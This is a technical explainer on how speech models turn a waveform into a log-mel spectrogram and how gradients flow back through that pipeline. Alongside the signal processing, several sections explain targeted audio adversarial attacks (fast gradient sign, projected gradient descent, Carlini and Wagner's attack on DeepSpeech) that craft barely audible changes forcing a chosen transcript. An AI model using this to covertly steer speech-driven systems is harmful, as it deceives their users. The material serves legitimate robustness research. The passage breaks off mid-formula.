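# The mel spectrogram pipeline: how a waveform becomes a differentiable, image-like array

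## Digital sound, gradients and adversarial examples

A mel spectrogram is a two-dimensional array that describes a sound. One axis is time and the other is frequency, on a scale that roughly follows how people hear pitch. Each number gives the sound's energy at one time and in one frequency band. Many speech recognisers, and many language models that accept spoken input, use the logarithm of this array (the log-mel spectrogram) as input instead of the sound itself. Engineers call the calculation that produces it the front end. Each of its few steps is differentiable, so backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can also calculate how each measurement in a recording affects the network's output. An attacker can use this information to make changes to the recording that people barely notice but that cause a machine to transcribe something else.

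### Sampling, decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals to produce samples. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. The sequence of samples is the waveform, a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, with $N = 16{,}000$ for one second of sound. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treat each sample as a signed 16-bit integer, so it lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Other software divides by 32,768 to get values between −1 and 1. Adding a second vector $\delta$ of the same length gives $x + \delta$, the waveform of both sounds played at once.

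The decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two sound levels on a logarithmic scale. Two amplitudes $a$ and $b$ differ by $20\log_{10}(a/b)$ dB. Their powers, which are squared amplitudes, differ by $10\log_{10}(a^2/b^2)$ dB, which is the same value because squaring a number doubles its logarithm. Multiplying the amplitude by ten adds 20 dB, and doubling it adds about 6 dB.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) applies this to a recording and whatever someone has added to it:

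$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A high SNR means a quiet addition. Carlini and Wagner instead compare only the peaks, subtracting the decibel level of the largest sample in $x$ from that of the largest sample in $\delta$. Their figures are negative because $\delta$ has the smaller peak, and a more negative figure means a quieter change.

Suppose the recording is a pure tone with a peak of 10,000 on the 16-bit scale, and the perturbation adds or subtracts exactly 100 at every sample. The average squared value is 50,000,000 for the tone and 10,000 for the perturbation, a ratio of 5,000, so the SNR is 37 dB. The peak measure gives −40 dB, since 100 is a hundredth of 10,000. The magnitudes differ by 3 dB because the tone is below its peak most of the time, while the perturbation is always at its peak. The difference is usually larger for speech, which has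 sharper peaks and pauses between words, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same measure. Neither measure captures audibility very well. A hiss that disappears under a loud vowel may be obvious in the silence after it, and Carlini and Wagner concede that their peak measure may be an imperfect measure of distortion.

### The four steps and the running settings

The pipeline from waveform to log-mel spectrogram goes as follows.

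1. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, fades each frame out towards its ends, and rewrites it as a sum of oscillations, with one complex number per frequency.
2. Squaring the magnitude of each complex number gives the power at that frequency. This step discards the phase, which is the point in its cycle at which each oscillation starts.
3. The mel filterbank adds up the power of neighbouring frequencies, using triangular weights, in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
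4. The logarithm compresses the enormous range of the resulting energies.

In the notation of *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026), a paper on recognising children's speech, one line covers everything:

$$F_n(m) = \log\left(\sum_k H_n(k)\,\bigl|\mathrm{DFT}\{x_m\}(k)\bigr|^2\right)$$

Here $x_m$ is the $m$-th frame after the fade, DFT is the discrete Fourier transform, $k$ is the frequency index, and $H_n(k)$ is the weight of frequency $k$ in mel band $n$.

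The numbers used from here on are those of Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, resample all audio to 16,000 Hz and compute 80 mel bands on 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. At 16 kHz that means frames of 400 samples and a hop of 160. The same values are the defaults in Keras' *WhisperAudioConverter*, a ready-made layer in the Keras deep-learning library, where the number of frames is simply the number of samples divided by the hop. Whisper always reads 30 seconds at a time and pads shorter recordings with silence, so its input has 480,000 / 160 = 3,000 frames. (Whisper also puts a floor under the logarithm and rescales the result.)

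One second of sound goes in as 16,000 samples and comes out as about 100 frames of 80 values, or about 8,000 numbers. Only 98 complete frames fit in an isolated second, so software has to pad the ends to reach 100. Neighbouring frames share 240 samples, so changing a single sample affects two or three columns of the array, and editing the sound in one column also changes the columns beside it.

### Which current models read log-mel input

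Developers have changed this recipe little since 2022, except that most newer models use 128 mel bands instead of the original Whisper's 80. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes resampling audio to 16 kHz and computing a 128-channel mel spectrogram with a 25 ms window and a 10 ms hop. The same four settings appear in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), about a model from the South Korean company Naver, and in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen Team's dedicated speech recogniser also takes 128-dimensional filterbank features, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe takes 128-dimensional log-mel features. According to *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026), the NVIDIA model ranked first among open-weight models on Hugging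 Face's English, multilingual and long-form speech recognition leaderboards on 6 November 2026.

Part of this uniformity comes from reusing trained weights. The audio encoders (the network layers that process the spectrogram first) in HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, in the French company Mistral's *Voxtral* (2025) and in *FireRedAudio* (2026) all start from the weights of Whisper large-v3. Those weights fit one kind of array, so a developer who reuses them has good reason to keep the front end that produces it. Reuse can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral trained a new encoder from scratch for *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), which transcribes speech as it arrives, and still chose a log-mel spectrogram with 128 bands and a hop of 160 samples.

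Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family includes models that use the usual mel front end and one that skips it. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, take mel filterbank inputs. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) specifies that the speech encoder's feature extractor turns 16 kHz audio into log-mel features. The 12-billion-parameter model instead takes 40-millisecond chunks of 640 raw samples, and a single matrix multiplication maps each chunk into the language model.

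Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, examined what the 12B model does with those raw samples. They compared the activity in each layer with log-mel features of the same speech, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for a perfect match. The score was very low at the input and rose to 0.95 by the third layer. Training had produced something close to a log-mel spectrogram inside the network, although the layers may also carry other information. The 12B model also transcribes speech less accurately than its smaller relatives. Harwath and colleagues cite a test on the GigaSpeech collection in which its word error rate was 23.9%, against 11.8% and 11.1% for the two models with a mel front end. The models differ in too many other ways to tell from this test whether the front end is responsible.

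Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, uses a mel spectrogram but has no separate audio encoder. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes how the front end sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins. This is a form of rounding, so the output stays constant within each bin and jumps at the boundaries. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, which matters for computing gradients.

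### Gradients with respect to the input

A loss is a single number that measures how far a model's output is from a desired output. For a speech recogniser, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right transcript. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a function of the model's weights $\theta$, the input $x$ and the transcript $y$. Training holds the recording fixed and computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The training algorithm then moves the weights a small step against this gradient. One can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per sample of the waveform, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that sample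 increases.

The chain rule makes this computable. A front end followed by a network is a sequence of steps $h_k = f_k(h_{k-1})$, starting from $h_0 = x$ and ending in an output $h_K$ from which one computes the loss. Each step has a Jacobian $J_k$, the matrix of the partial derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. The chain rule multiplies them:

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_K^\top\, \nabla_{h_K} L$$

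For one second of sound, the Jacobian of the whole front end has 8,000 × 16,000 entries, or 128 million. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, avoids building this matrix. It starts with the vector at the right-hand end of the formula and multiplies it by one transposed Jacobian after another, so every intermediate result is also a vector. The operation $v \mapsto J_k^\top v$ is called the vector–Jacobian product. To make a new step differentiable, a programmer only has to supply a rule for this product.

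Many steps have a simple vector–Jacobian product. If a step multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $A$, the product is $A^\top v$. If a step applies a function $\varphi$ to each number separately, the product is $v$ with each $v_i$ multiplied by the derivative $\varphi'$ at the corresponding input.

A toy version of the front end illustrates both rules. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4. Their squares, 9 and 16, add to 25, and the natural logarithm of 25 is about 3.219. The backward pass starts with 1 and multiplies it by the derivative of the logarithm at 25, which is 1/25, to give 0.04. The addition passes 0.04 to both of its inputs. The squaring step multiplies by twice the original values, 6 and 8, so the gradient is (0.24, 0.32). If the second input rises from 4 to 4.1, the predicted increase from the gradient is 0.032, and the actual increase is 0.0319.

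### Adversarial examples and two ways to compute them

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ made by deliberately altering $x$ slightly so that the model's output is wrong. In a targeted attack, the output must also be one that the attacker chose in advance. This distinction is important for speech because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker gains little by making a recogniser misspell "sentence". They count an attack as successful only when the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly. They also assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model and all its parameters and can therefore compute $\nabla_x L$. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may have only the model's outputs.

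"Slightly" also needs a definition. Image researchers most often limit how much any one pixel can change, and Carlini and Wagner apply the same convention to sound, where the change $\delta_i$ to every sample $i$ must satisfy $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest gradient attack under this limit, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

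$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Every sample moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Choosing this perturbation requires only the sign of the gradient if we treat the loss as linear near $x$. With $g = \nabla_x L$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and magnitude $\varepsilon$, which gives a total of $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$.

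That total grows with the number of samples even though no sample moves further than before. If each of 16,000 derivatives has size 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is 10, one sample adds only 0.001 to the loss, but all of them together add 16. The linear explanation of adversarial examples is based on this effect. It holds that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out this explanation using a simple weighted sum. In one of the original experiments, the method made an image classifier wrong on 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

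The straight-line estimate is good only close to $x$, however, and a full step of $\varepsilon$ may overshoot. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Bigl(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every sample to the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, and to the range that the audio format can store. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterative version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. People usually call it the basic iterative method when it starts from $x$ itself. The more general name is projected gradient descent, which often starts from a random point within the limit. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen transcript and the plus sign with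 a minus, so that each step makes the chosen transcript more probable. Every iteration requires one forward and one backward pass through the model.

In either formula, $x$ can be the 100-by-80 array or the waveform. If an attacker uses the array, the backward pass can stop there, but the result is an altered array, and there may be no recording that produces it. To get a sound file, the attacker has to use the waveform and continue the backward pass through the logarithm, the filterbank, the squared magnitude and the Fourier transform. Carlini and Wagner did this for DeepSpeech, an older recogniser with a related front end, by differentiating from the final loss to the individual audio samples.

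## The short-time Fourier transform and the power spectrogram

The Fourier transform is the first step applied to the waveform, so the backward pass goes through it last before reaching the samples.

### Frames, window and Fourier transform

Let $x[t]$ be sample $t$ of the waveform, counting from zero. From here on, $N$ is the number of samples in one frame (400), $H$ is the hop (160), and $n$ counts samples within a frame. Frame $m$ consists of the samples from $x[mH]$ to $x[mH+N-1]$. The front end multiplies it, sample by sample, by a fixed curve $w$ called the window, and takes the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of the product:

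$$X_m[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x[mH+n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

Apart from padding, this is the expression in the documentation of PyTorch's STFT function, *torch.stft*. Here $j$ is the square root of −1, and $e^{-j\theta}$ means $\cos\theta - j\sin\theta$. The real part of $X_m[k]$ therefore measures how closely the windowed frame matches a cosine that completes $k$ cycles within the frame, and the imaginary part does the same for a sine with its sign reversed. Any oscillation at that frequency is a mixture of the two. The magnitude $|X_m[k]|$ gives the oscillation's strength, and the angle $\varphi$ of $X_m[k]$ gives its phase.

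A frame lasts 25 ms, so $k$ cycles per frame is $40k$ cycles per second, and neighbouring frequencies (usually called bins) are 40 Hz apart. The DFT of 400 samples has 400 bins, but for real-valued input the upper half mirrors the lower half with the sign of the imaginary part flipped, so software normally keeps only the first $N/2 + 1 = 201$ bins, which run from 0 to 8,000 Hz.

### What the Hann window does

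Cutting a frame out of a longer sound can spread a tone's energy into bins far from its frequency, an effect called spectral leakage. A 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly 25 cycles in a 25 ms frame, so without a window all of its energy falls in bin 25. A 1,020 Hz tone completes 25.5 cycles. The DFT can only combine oscillations that fit a whole number of times into the frame, which amounts to treating the frame as if it repeated end to end. The repeated 1,020 Hz tone has a jump at every join, and reproducing those jumps takes a bit of every frequency.

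The Hann window fades the frame in and out so that there is no jump:

$$w[n] = \tfrac12\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right)$$

The Hann window is 0 at the start of the frame, rises to 1 in the middle and falls back towards 0. *Learnable Adaptive Time-Frequency Representation via Differentiable Short-Time Fourier Transform* (Leiber, Marnissi and colleagues, 2025) normalises its windows using the fact that the STFT of a pure tone is the Fourier transform of the window, shifted to the tone's frequency. The window therefore determines the shape of every peak in the spectrogram, including how much it leaks into other bins. For the 1,020 Hz tone, the bin at 1,440 Hz is roughly 26 dB below the peak without a window, or about a twentieth of the amplitude. With a Hann window it is about 70 dB below, or one part in 3,000. In speech, a vowel's low frequencies can be far stronger than its high ones,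 so 26 dB would often not be enough to keep the loud part from covering the quiet part.

The Hann window also widens the peak. The 1,000 Hz tone that occupied one bin without a window now occupies three, and the bins at 960 and 1,040 Hz each hold a quarter of the power of the middle one. Most audio software uses a window despite this, and the Python library librosa uses the Hann window by default. PyTorch's short-time Fourier transform function weights all samples equally unless the caller specifies a window, and since version 2.1 it has issued a warning when none is specified.

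### Frame length and hop

The bin spacing is the sampling rate divided by the frame length in samples, which equals one over the frame's duration. Frames of 50 ms have bins 20 Hz apart, and frames of 12.5 ms have bins 80 Hz apart. Finer frequency detail requires a longer frame, and everything within a frame ends up in the same column.

In a low voice, the vocal folds might open and close 100 times per second, producing energy at 100, 200, 300 Hz and so on. A 25 ms frame barely separates these harmonics, because a Hann peak is several bins wide. A 5 ms frame has bins 200 Hz apart and blurs the harmonics together, but it can show the individual pulses of the vocal folds, which are 10 ms apart. A single click has a flat power spectrum wherever it occurs in the frame. Its position affects only the overall level, which depends on the height of the window at that point.

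Frame length affects speech synthesisers trained by comparing spectrograms. Wang, Takaki and Yamagishi (2019), in *Neural source-filter waveform models for statistical parametric speech synthesis*, add up three spectral distances computed with frames of 5, 20 and 120 ms. An earlier paper on the same family of models, *Neural source-filter-based waveform model for statistical parametric speech synthesis* (2018), reports that with only one distance, the generated samples clustered around a single peak in each frame, which produced a buzzing pulse-train noise. Adding a distance with 5 ms frames reduced the noise.

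Padding a frame with zeros before the DFT does not avoid the trade-off between time and frequency resolution. In *STFT spectral loss for training a neural speech waveform model*, Takaki, Nakashika and colleagues (2018) pad 400-sample frames to 512 samples because the fast Fourier transform (FFT), the standard algorithm for the DFT, works especially well when the frame length is a power of two. This gives 257 bins spaced 31.25 Hz apart. But as Leiber and colleagues point out, the extra bins only interpolate between values that the original 400 samples already determine, so two tones that merged before padding still merge.

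The hop is a separate choice. Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021), in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio*, compare the hop and the number of bins to the pixel resolution of a digital picture, while the window determines how much each event smears, however fine the pixels are. They define the redundancy of an STFT as the number of bins (counting the mirrored half) divided by the hop. With Whisper's settings this is 400/160 = 2.5, so the STFT contains two and a half times as many numbers as the waveform. (It follows that most arrays of this size are not the STFT of any sound.)

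A trained network is effectively tied to the frame length and hop it learned from. Wilkins, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *STFT Frontend Mismatch in Pretrained Audio Spectrogram Transformers*, tested this on the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a sound classifier trained with the same 400-sample window and 160-sample hop. Its mean average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.456 on a large collection of labelled sounds. Halving both the window and the hop cut the score to 0.224. With windows of 100 samples, or with no overlap, it was often below 0.1. The change in resolution may not explain the whole drop, because a new hop also changes the number of columns, and the researchers had to stretch or crop the network's position codes to fit. Adding a small network that took the window and hop lengths as inputs recovered part of the loss, raising the median score for 1,600-sample windows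 from 0.166 to 0.313.

### Padding at the edges

If the first frame starts at sample 0 and every frame stays inside the recording, samples near the ends get very little weight because they fall only where the window is close to zero. Most software therefore pads the waveform by half a frame on each side, so that frame $m$ is centred on sample $mH$. With this padding, PyTorch's formulas give 101 frames for one second of sound, and Whisper's code drops the last one to leave 100.

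PyTorch fills the extra 200 samples with a mirror image of the sound next to the edge. librosa fills them with zeros by default, although an older version used reflection. The same recording can therefore produce different outer columns in different libraries or versions of librosa. AudioLabs, a German audio research institute, notes in its teaching material that the difference affects more than one frame at each end whenever the hop is less than half a frame. With a hop of 160, the padding reaches the first two frames. This matters more for a one-word command than for a 30-second recording.

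### One fixed matrix, and its transpose

Padding copies samples or inserts zeros. Framing selects samples, windowing multiplies them by constants, and the DFT adds them up with constant weights. None of these operations ever multiplies one sample by another, so the whole STFT is a single matrix $A$ applied to the waveform:

$$X = Ax$$

Takaki and colleagues draw this matrix, which has one row for each pair of frame and bin. The row for frame $m$ and bin $k$ contains $w[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$ at the 400 positions of that frame and zeros everywhere else. Each frame's block of rows is shifted one hop to the right of the previous block. For one second of sound and 101 frames, $A$ has 20,301 rows and 16,000 columns, or about 325 million entries, nearly all of them zero. Software gets the same result with the FFT and never builds $A$.

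Because the STFT is linear, $A(x+\delta) = Ax + A\delta$. The STFT of a perturbed recording is the STFT of the original plus the STFT of the perturbation, so what an attacker adds at this stage doesn't depend on what the speaker says. The derivative of $Ax$ with respect to $x$ is $A$, so the Jacobian of the STFT is also the same for every input.

The backward pass needs the transpose. Suppose the later steps have delivered, for each frame and bin, the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the real part and the imaginary part of $X_m[k]$. Wang and colleagues pack the two into one complex number:

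$$G_m[k] = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{Re}\,X_m[k]} + j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{Im}\,X_m[k]}$$

The real part of $X_m[k]$ depends on windowed sample $n$ with weight $\cos(2\pi kn/N)$, and the imaginary part with weight $-\sin(2\pi kn/N)$. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by its weight and sums over the bins. The result is the gradient for windowed sample $n$ of frame $m$:

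$$b_m[n] = \mathrm{Re}\sum_k G_m[k]\,e^{+j2\pi kn/N}$$

This is an inverse DFT without the usual division by $N$, so an inverse FFT can compute it quickly. If the front end padded the frame with zeros before the DFT, the entries of $b_m$ beyond the original frame are gradients with respect to that padding, and Wang and colleagues discard them.

It remains to undo the windowing and framing. Each sample of the waveform appears in several frames, and its gradient is the sum of what each of them contributes, weighted by the window:

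$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[t]} = \sum_{m} w[t-mH]\; b_m[t-mH]$$

The sum includes only the two or three frames that contain sample $t$. Near the ends of the waveform, reflect padding adds another contribution, because each mirrored sample is a copy of a real one and its gradient is added to the original's. Zero padding adds no such contribution.

The backward pass through the STFT applies an inverse transform to each frame, windows the result, and overlaps and adds the frames. Audio engineers use the same procedure to turn an edited STFT back into sound. *Phase recovery with Bregman divergences for audio source separation* (2020) states that for some settings, such as a Hann window with 75% overlap, the conjugate transpose of the STFT matrix is its inverse up to a constant factor. With Whisper's 60% overlap, this relation is only approximate. Applying the STFT and then its conjugate transpose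 multiplies each sample by a factor that varies by about 9% on either side of its average. The backward pass is therefore very nearly a synthesiser that turns a table of desired changes by time and frequency into a waveform.

So far the window has been a constant, but it too can have a gradient. The difficulty is that a frame length is a whole number of samples, and one can't differentiate with respect to a whole number. Zhao, Subramani and Smaragdis (2020), in *Optimizing Short-Time Fourier Transform Parameters via Gradient Descent*, showed a way to obtain gradients for the window length and the hop nonetheless. In the version by Leiber and colleagues, the DFT keeps a fixed size while the window inside it has a real-valued width $\theta$. The width enters the formula only through $w$, so

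$$\frac{\partial X_m[k]}{\partial\theta} = \sum_n \frac{\partial w_\theta[n]}{\partial\theta}\,x[mH+n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

which is simply another STFT, computed with the derivative of the window in place of the window. Martinsson and Sandsten, in *A differentiable Mel spectrogram layer for neural networks*, trained the width of a bell-shaped Gaussian window together with small networks that recognise spoken digits. On average, the trainable window gave higher test accuracy than a fixed one for nearly all the starting widths they tried. When the starting width was large, though, training mostly left it close to where it began. An attacker has no use for this gradient, because the victim's window is fixed and only the sound can change.

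### The squared magnitude and its gradient

The power spectrogram is the sum of the squares of the two parts:

$$P_m[k] = |X_m[k]|^2 = (\mathrm{Re}\,X_m[k])^2 + (\mathrm{Im}\,X_m[k])^2$$

Computing the power is the first nonlinear step. Doubling the waveform's amplitude quadruples the power. The power of two sounds together is usually not the sum of their powers, because they can reinforce or cancel each other.

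To find the derivative for one frame, drop the index $m$ and differentiate both squares with respect to sample $n$ of the frame:

$$\frac{\partial |X[k]|^2}{\partial x[n]} = 2\,\mathrm{Re}X[k]\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Re}X[k]}{\partial x[n]} + 2\,\mathrm{Im}X[k]\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Im}X[k]}{\partial x[n]}$$

For any two complex numbers $a$ and $b$, the real part of $\overline{a}\,b$ is the product of their real parts plus the product of their imaginary parts, where $\overline{a}$ (the complex conjugate) is $a$ with its imaginary part negated. The derivative of $X[k]$ with respect to $x[n]$ is the matrix entry $w[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$. Hence

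$$\frac{\partial |X[k]|^2}{\partial x[n]} = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\overline{X[k]}\;w[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}\right)$$

Writing $X[k]$ as a magnitude and a phase, $|X[k]|\,e^{j\varphi}$, turns this into

$$2\,|X[k]|\;w[n]\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi\right)$$

This is an oscillation in $n$ at the frequency of bin $k$. Its amplitude rises and falls with the window, and its phase $\varphi$ is the recording's phase at that frequency.

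The phase appears in the gradient even though the output doesn't contain it. The output measures how strong the oscillation is, while the gradient describes the most efficient way to strengthen it, which is to add another oscillation whose crests coincide with the existing ones. The positions of those crests depend on the input, which is available during backpropagation because the values from the forward pass are kept. For example, the waveforms $x$ and $-x$ have identical power spectrograms, but their gradients have opposite signs.

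For a 1,000 Hz tone with amplitude 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, $|X[25]|$ is 10 and the power is 100, because the Hann weights add up to 200. We then add a second tone with the same frequency and a hundredth of the amplitude.

| Position of the added tone | Change predicted by the gradient | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| crest on crest | +2 | 102.01 |
| a quarter of a cycle off | 0 | 100.01 |
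| crest on trough | −2 | 98.01 |

At 16,000 samples per second, a quarter of a cycle at 1,000 Hz lasts four samples, or a quarter of a millisecond. A perturbation that follows the gradient at this frequency loses its first-order effect if it shifts by that much relative to the speech, and a shift of half a millisecond reverses the effect.

The same result can be written for all bins together. If $v_m[k]$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $P_m[k]$, the complex number that enters the inverse DFT is $G_m[k] = 2\,v_m[k]\,X_m[k]$. The backward pass multiplies each cell of the recording's own STFT by the real number $2\,v_m[k]$, which may be negative, and resynthesises a waveform. The gradient is therefore a filtered copy of the sound, with a filter that changes from frame to frame. A frame of exact digital silence has zero gradient through the power spectrogram because every $X_m[k]$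 in it is zero.

### How much phase is really lost

The 201 powers of a single frame fit any combination of phases, so the frame's phase information is lost completely. Overlapping frames recover some of it indirectly, because phases chosen independently for two neighbouring frames would imply different values for the samples they share. Phase retrieval algorithms use this constraint to rebuild a waveform from magnitudes alone. Marafioti and colleagues compared three of them on speech and music, with redundancies from 2 to 32, and found that quality improved with redundancy. The usual speech front end has a redundancy of 2.5, near the bottom of that range. No amount of overlap can determine the waveform's overall sign, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same powers in every frame.

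It is less clear whether listeners notice the missing phase. Takaki and colleagues trained speech generators with and without a phase term in the loss, and 158 listeners rated the speech as more natural when the term was included. But *Neural source-filter-based waveform model for statistical parametric speech synthesis* reports no gain in quality from a phase term in a different generator, even though training reduced the phase error.

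### Plain magnitude and the kink at zero

Some front ends use $|X|$ instead of $|X|^2$. *Reconstructing the Vocal Tract with Differentiable Acoustic Simulation* (2026), for example, fits a simulated vocal tract to recorded speech through a log-mel spectrogram built on plain magnitudes. After the mel filterbank sums the bins, squaring or taking a square root no longer converts one version to the other. With weights of 1, magnitudes of 3 and 4 sum to 7, while their powers sum to 25, whose square root is 5.

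They also behave differently near zero. The derivative of the magnitude is

$$\frac{\partial |X[k]|}{\partial x[n]} = w[n]\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi\right)$$

which is the same windowed sinusoid without the factor $2|X[k]|$. That factor is what makes power well behaved. As a bin gets quieter, the gradient of its power shrinks smoothly to zero. The gradient of its magnitude stays the same size however quiet the bin gets, and it points wherever the phase happens to point. At exactly zero there is no phase, so there is no derivative either. Plotted over the real and imaginary parts of $X$, power is a round bowl and magnitude is a cone standing on its tip.

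Software has to return something at the tip, and what it returns depends on how the programmer wrote the magnitude. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the documentation of the library's differentiation system, gives rules that apply to each elementary operation, in this order:

1. If the derivative exists, use it.
2. If the function is convex (bowl-shaped) around the point, use the smallest of the slopes that stay below it.
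3. If it is concave, do the same with the function upside down.
4. If the function at least has a value there, extend the derivative by continuity. The result can be infinite, as for the square root at 0.
5. If the function has no value there, the gradient is arbitrary. Most functions return NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result).
6. If the operation isn't a deterministic function, raise an error when someone asks for its gradient.

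An absolute-value function falls under the second rule. The planes that touch the tip of the cone from below include a flat one, so the gradient there is zero. Computing the same function as $\sqrt{(\mathrm{Re}X)^2 + (\mathrm{Im}X)^2}$ instead gives NaN. At zero, the square root of the sum of squares $P$ has an infinite derivative, $1/(2\sqrt{P})$, while the squares have derivative 0. The chain rule multiplies infinity by zero, which is NaN in computer arithmetic.

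The PyTorch forum post *Gradient of a variable became NaN after first batch* describes a gradient that was normal at the spectrogram but NaN at the waveform when the magnitude was computed as the square root of the power. The likely cause is a bin with zero power. One such bin makes the gradient NaN across the whole frame, because the inverse DFT mixes every bin into every sample and any sum that includes NaN is NaN. The simplest remedy is to use power instead of magnitude. Otherwise, adding a small constant under the root keeps its derivative finite. A constant of $10^{-5}$, for instance, limits the derivative to about 158.

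### Complex gradients

The waveform and its power spectrogram are real, but the STFT values computed between them are complex, and libraries use different conventions for complex gradients. If $z = a + jb$, the loss has a derivative with respect to each of $a$ and $b$. A library can combine these into one complex number with a plus sign, as in the definition of $G$ above, or with a minus sign, which gives the complex conjugate.

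PyTorch uses the plus sign. Its documentation describes the gradient as the derivative with respect to the conjugate $z^*$. The loss falls fastest in the direction of the negative gradient, so ordinary training algorithms work on complex parameters unchanged. TensorFlow does the same, while JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, uses the other convention. *A tutorial on automatic differentiation with complex numbers* (Krämer, 2024) gives a quick test, which is to compute the gradient of $\tfrac12 z^2$ at $1 + i$ (mathematicians write $i$ for $j$). PyTorch and TensorFlow returned $1 - i$, and JAX returned $1 + i$.

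The choice of convention does not affect the gradient at the waveform. The squared magnitude passes back $2vX$ under one convention and $2v\overline{X}$ under the other. The Fourier step then multiplies by $e^{+j2\pi kn/N}$ in the first case and by $e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$ in the second, and takes the real part. The two products are conjugates, so their real parts are equal. More generally, according to PyTorch's documentation, a function from real numbers to real numbers has the same gradient as it would if it used only real arithmetic internally.

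The convention does matter when someone writes a custom gradient rule for one of the steps or edits the complex gradient between them. If the squared magnitude follows one convention and the Fourier step the other, no error message appears, but the resulting sinusoid has phase $-\varphi$ instead of $\varphi$. Its frequency and amplitude are correct, but its crests no longer line up with those of the sound.

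## The mel filterbank

The mel filterbank reduces each frame's 201 powers to 80 band energies. Its band widths come from experiments on how people judge pitch.

### Where the mel scale comes from

In 1937 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens and two colleagues asked listeners which tone sounded half as high as another. They built a scale from the answers and named its unit the mel, after "melody". Stevens soon discarded this version, according to Greenwood's 2009 post *Frequency to Mel Formula* on a mailing list for hearing researchers. The scale engineers use descends from a second one, which Stevens and John Volkmann published in 1940. For that one, listeners divided a range of frequencies into four steps that sounded equal. By convention, a 1,000 Hz tone has a pitch of 1,000 mels. Equal steps in mels get wider in hertz as frequency rises.

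As a student in 1956, Donald Greenwood helped run a follow-up experiment for Stevens. Listeners set the dividing tones higher when they heard the tones in ascending order than in descending order. Greenwood later compared both sets of results with the 1940 scale and reports that only the ascending ones matched it. The 1940 experiment had not controlled for listening order, so the scale may partly reflect that order. Greenwood also notes that Lewis did not replicate the scale in 1942, and that apparently nobody else checked it before 1956. Elmasian and Birnbaum (1984) derived a pitch scale from listeners' comparisons of tones and got something close to the musical scale, on which every octave (a doubling of frequency) has the same size.

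The mel scale has some support from outside hearing research. In *On the relationship between speech and hearing*, Umesh, Cohen and Nelson (2024) used only speech data to look for a frequency scale that would map one person's speech sounds onto the same sounds from another person. The result resembled the mel scale. A speech recogniser has to treat different speakers' vowels alike, so this may be a better reason to use such a scale than the original pitch judgements.

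### Two formulas

The most common formula is

$$\mathrm{mel}(f) = 2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

and its inverse is
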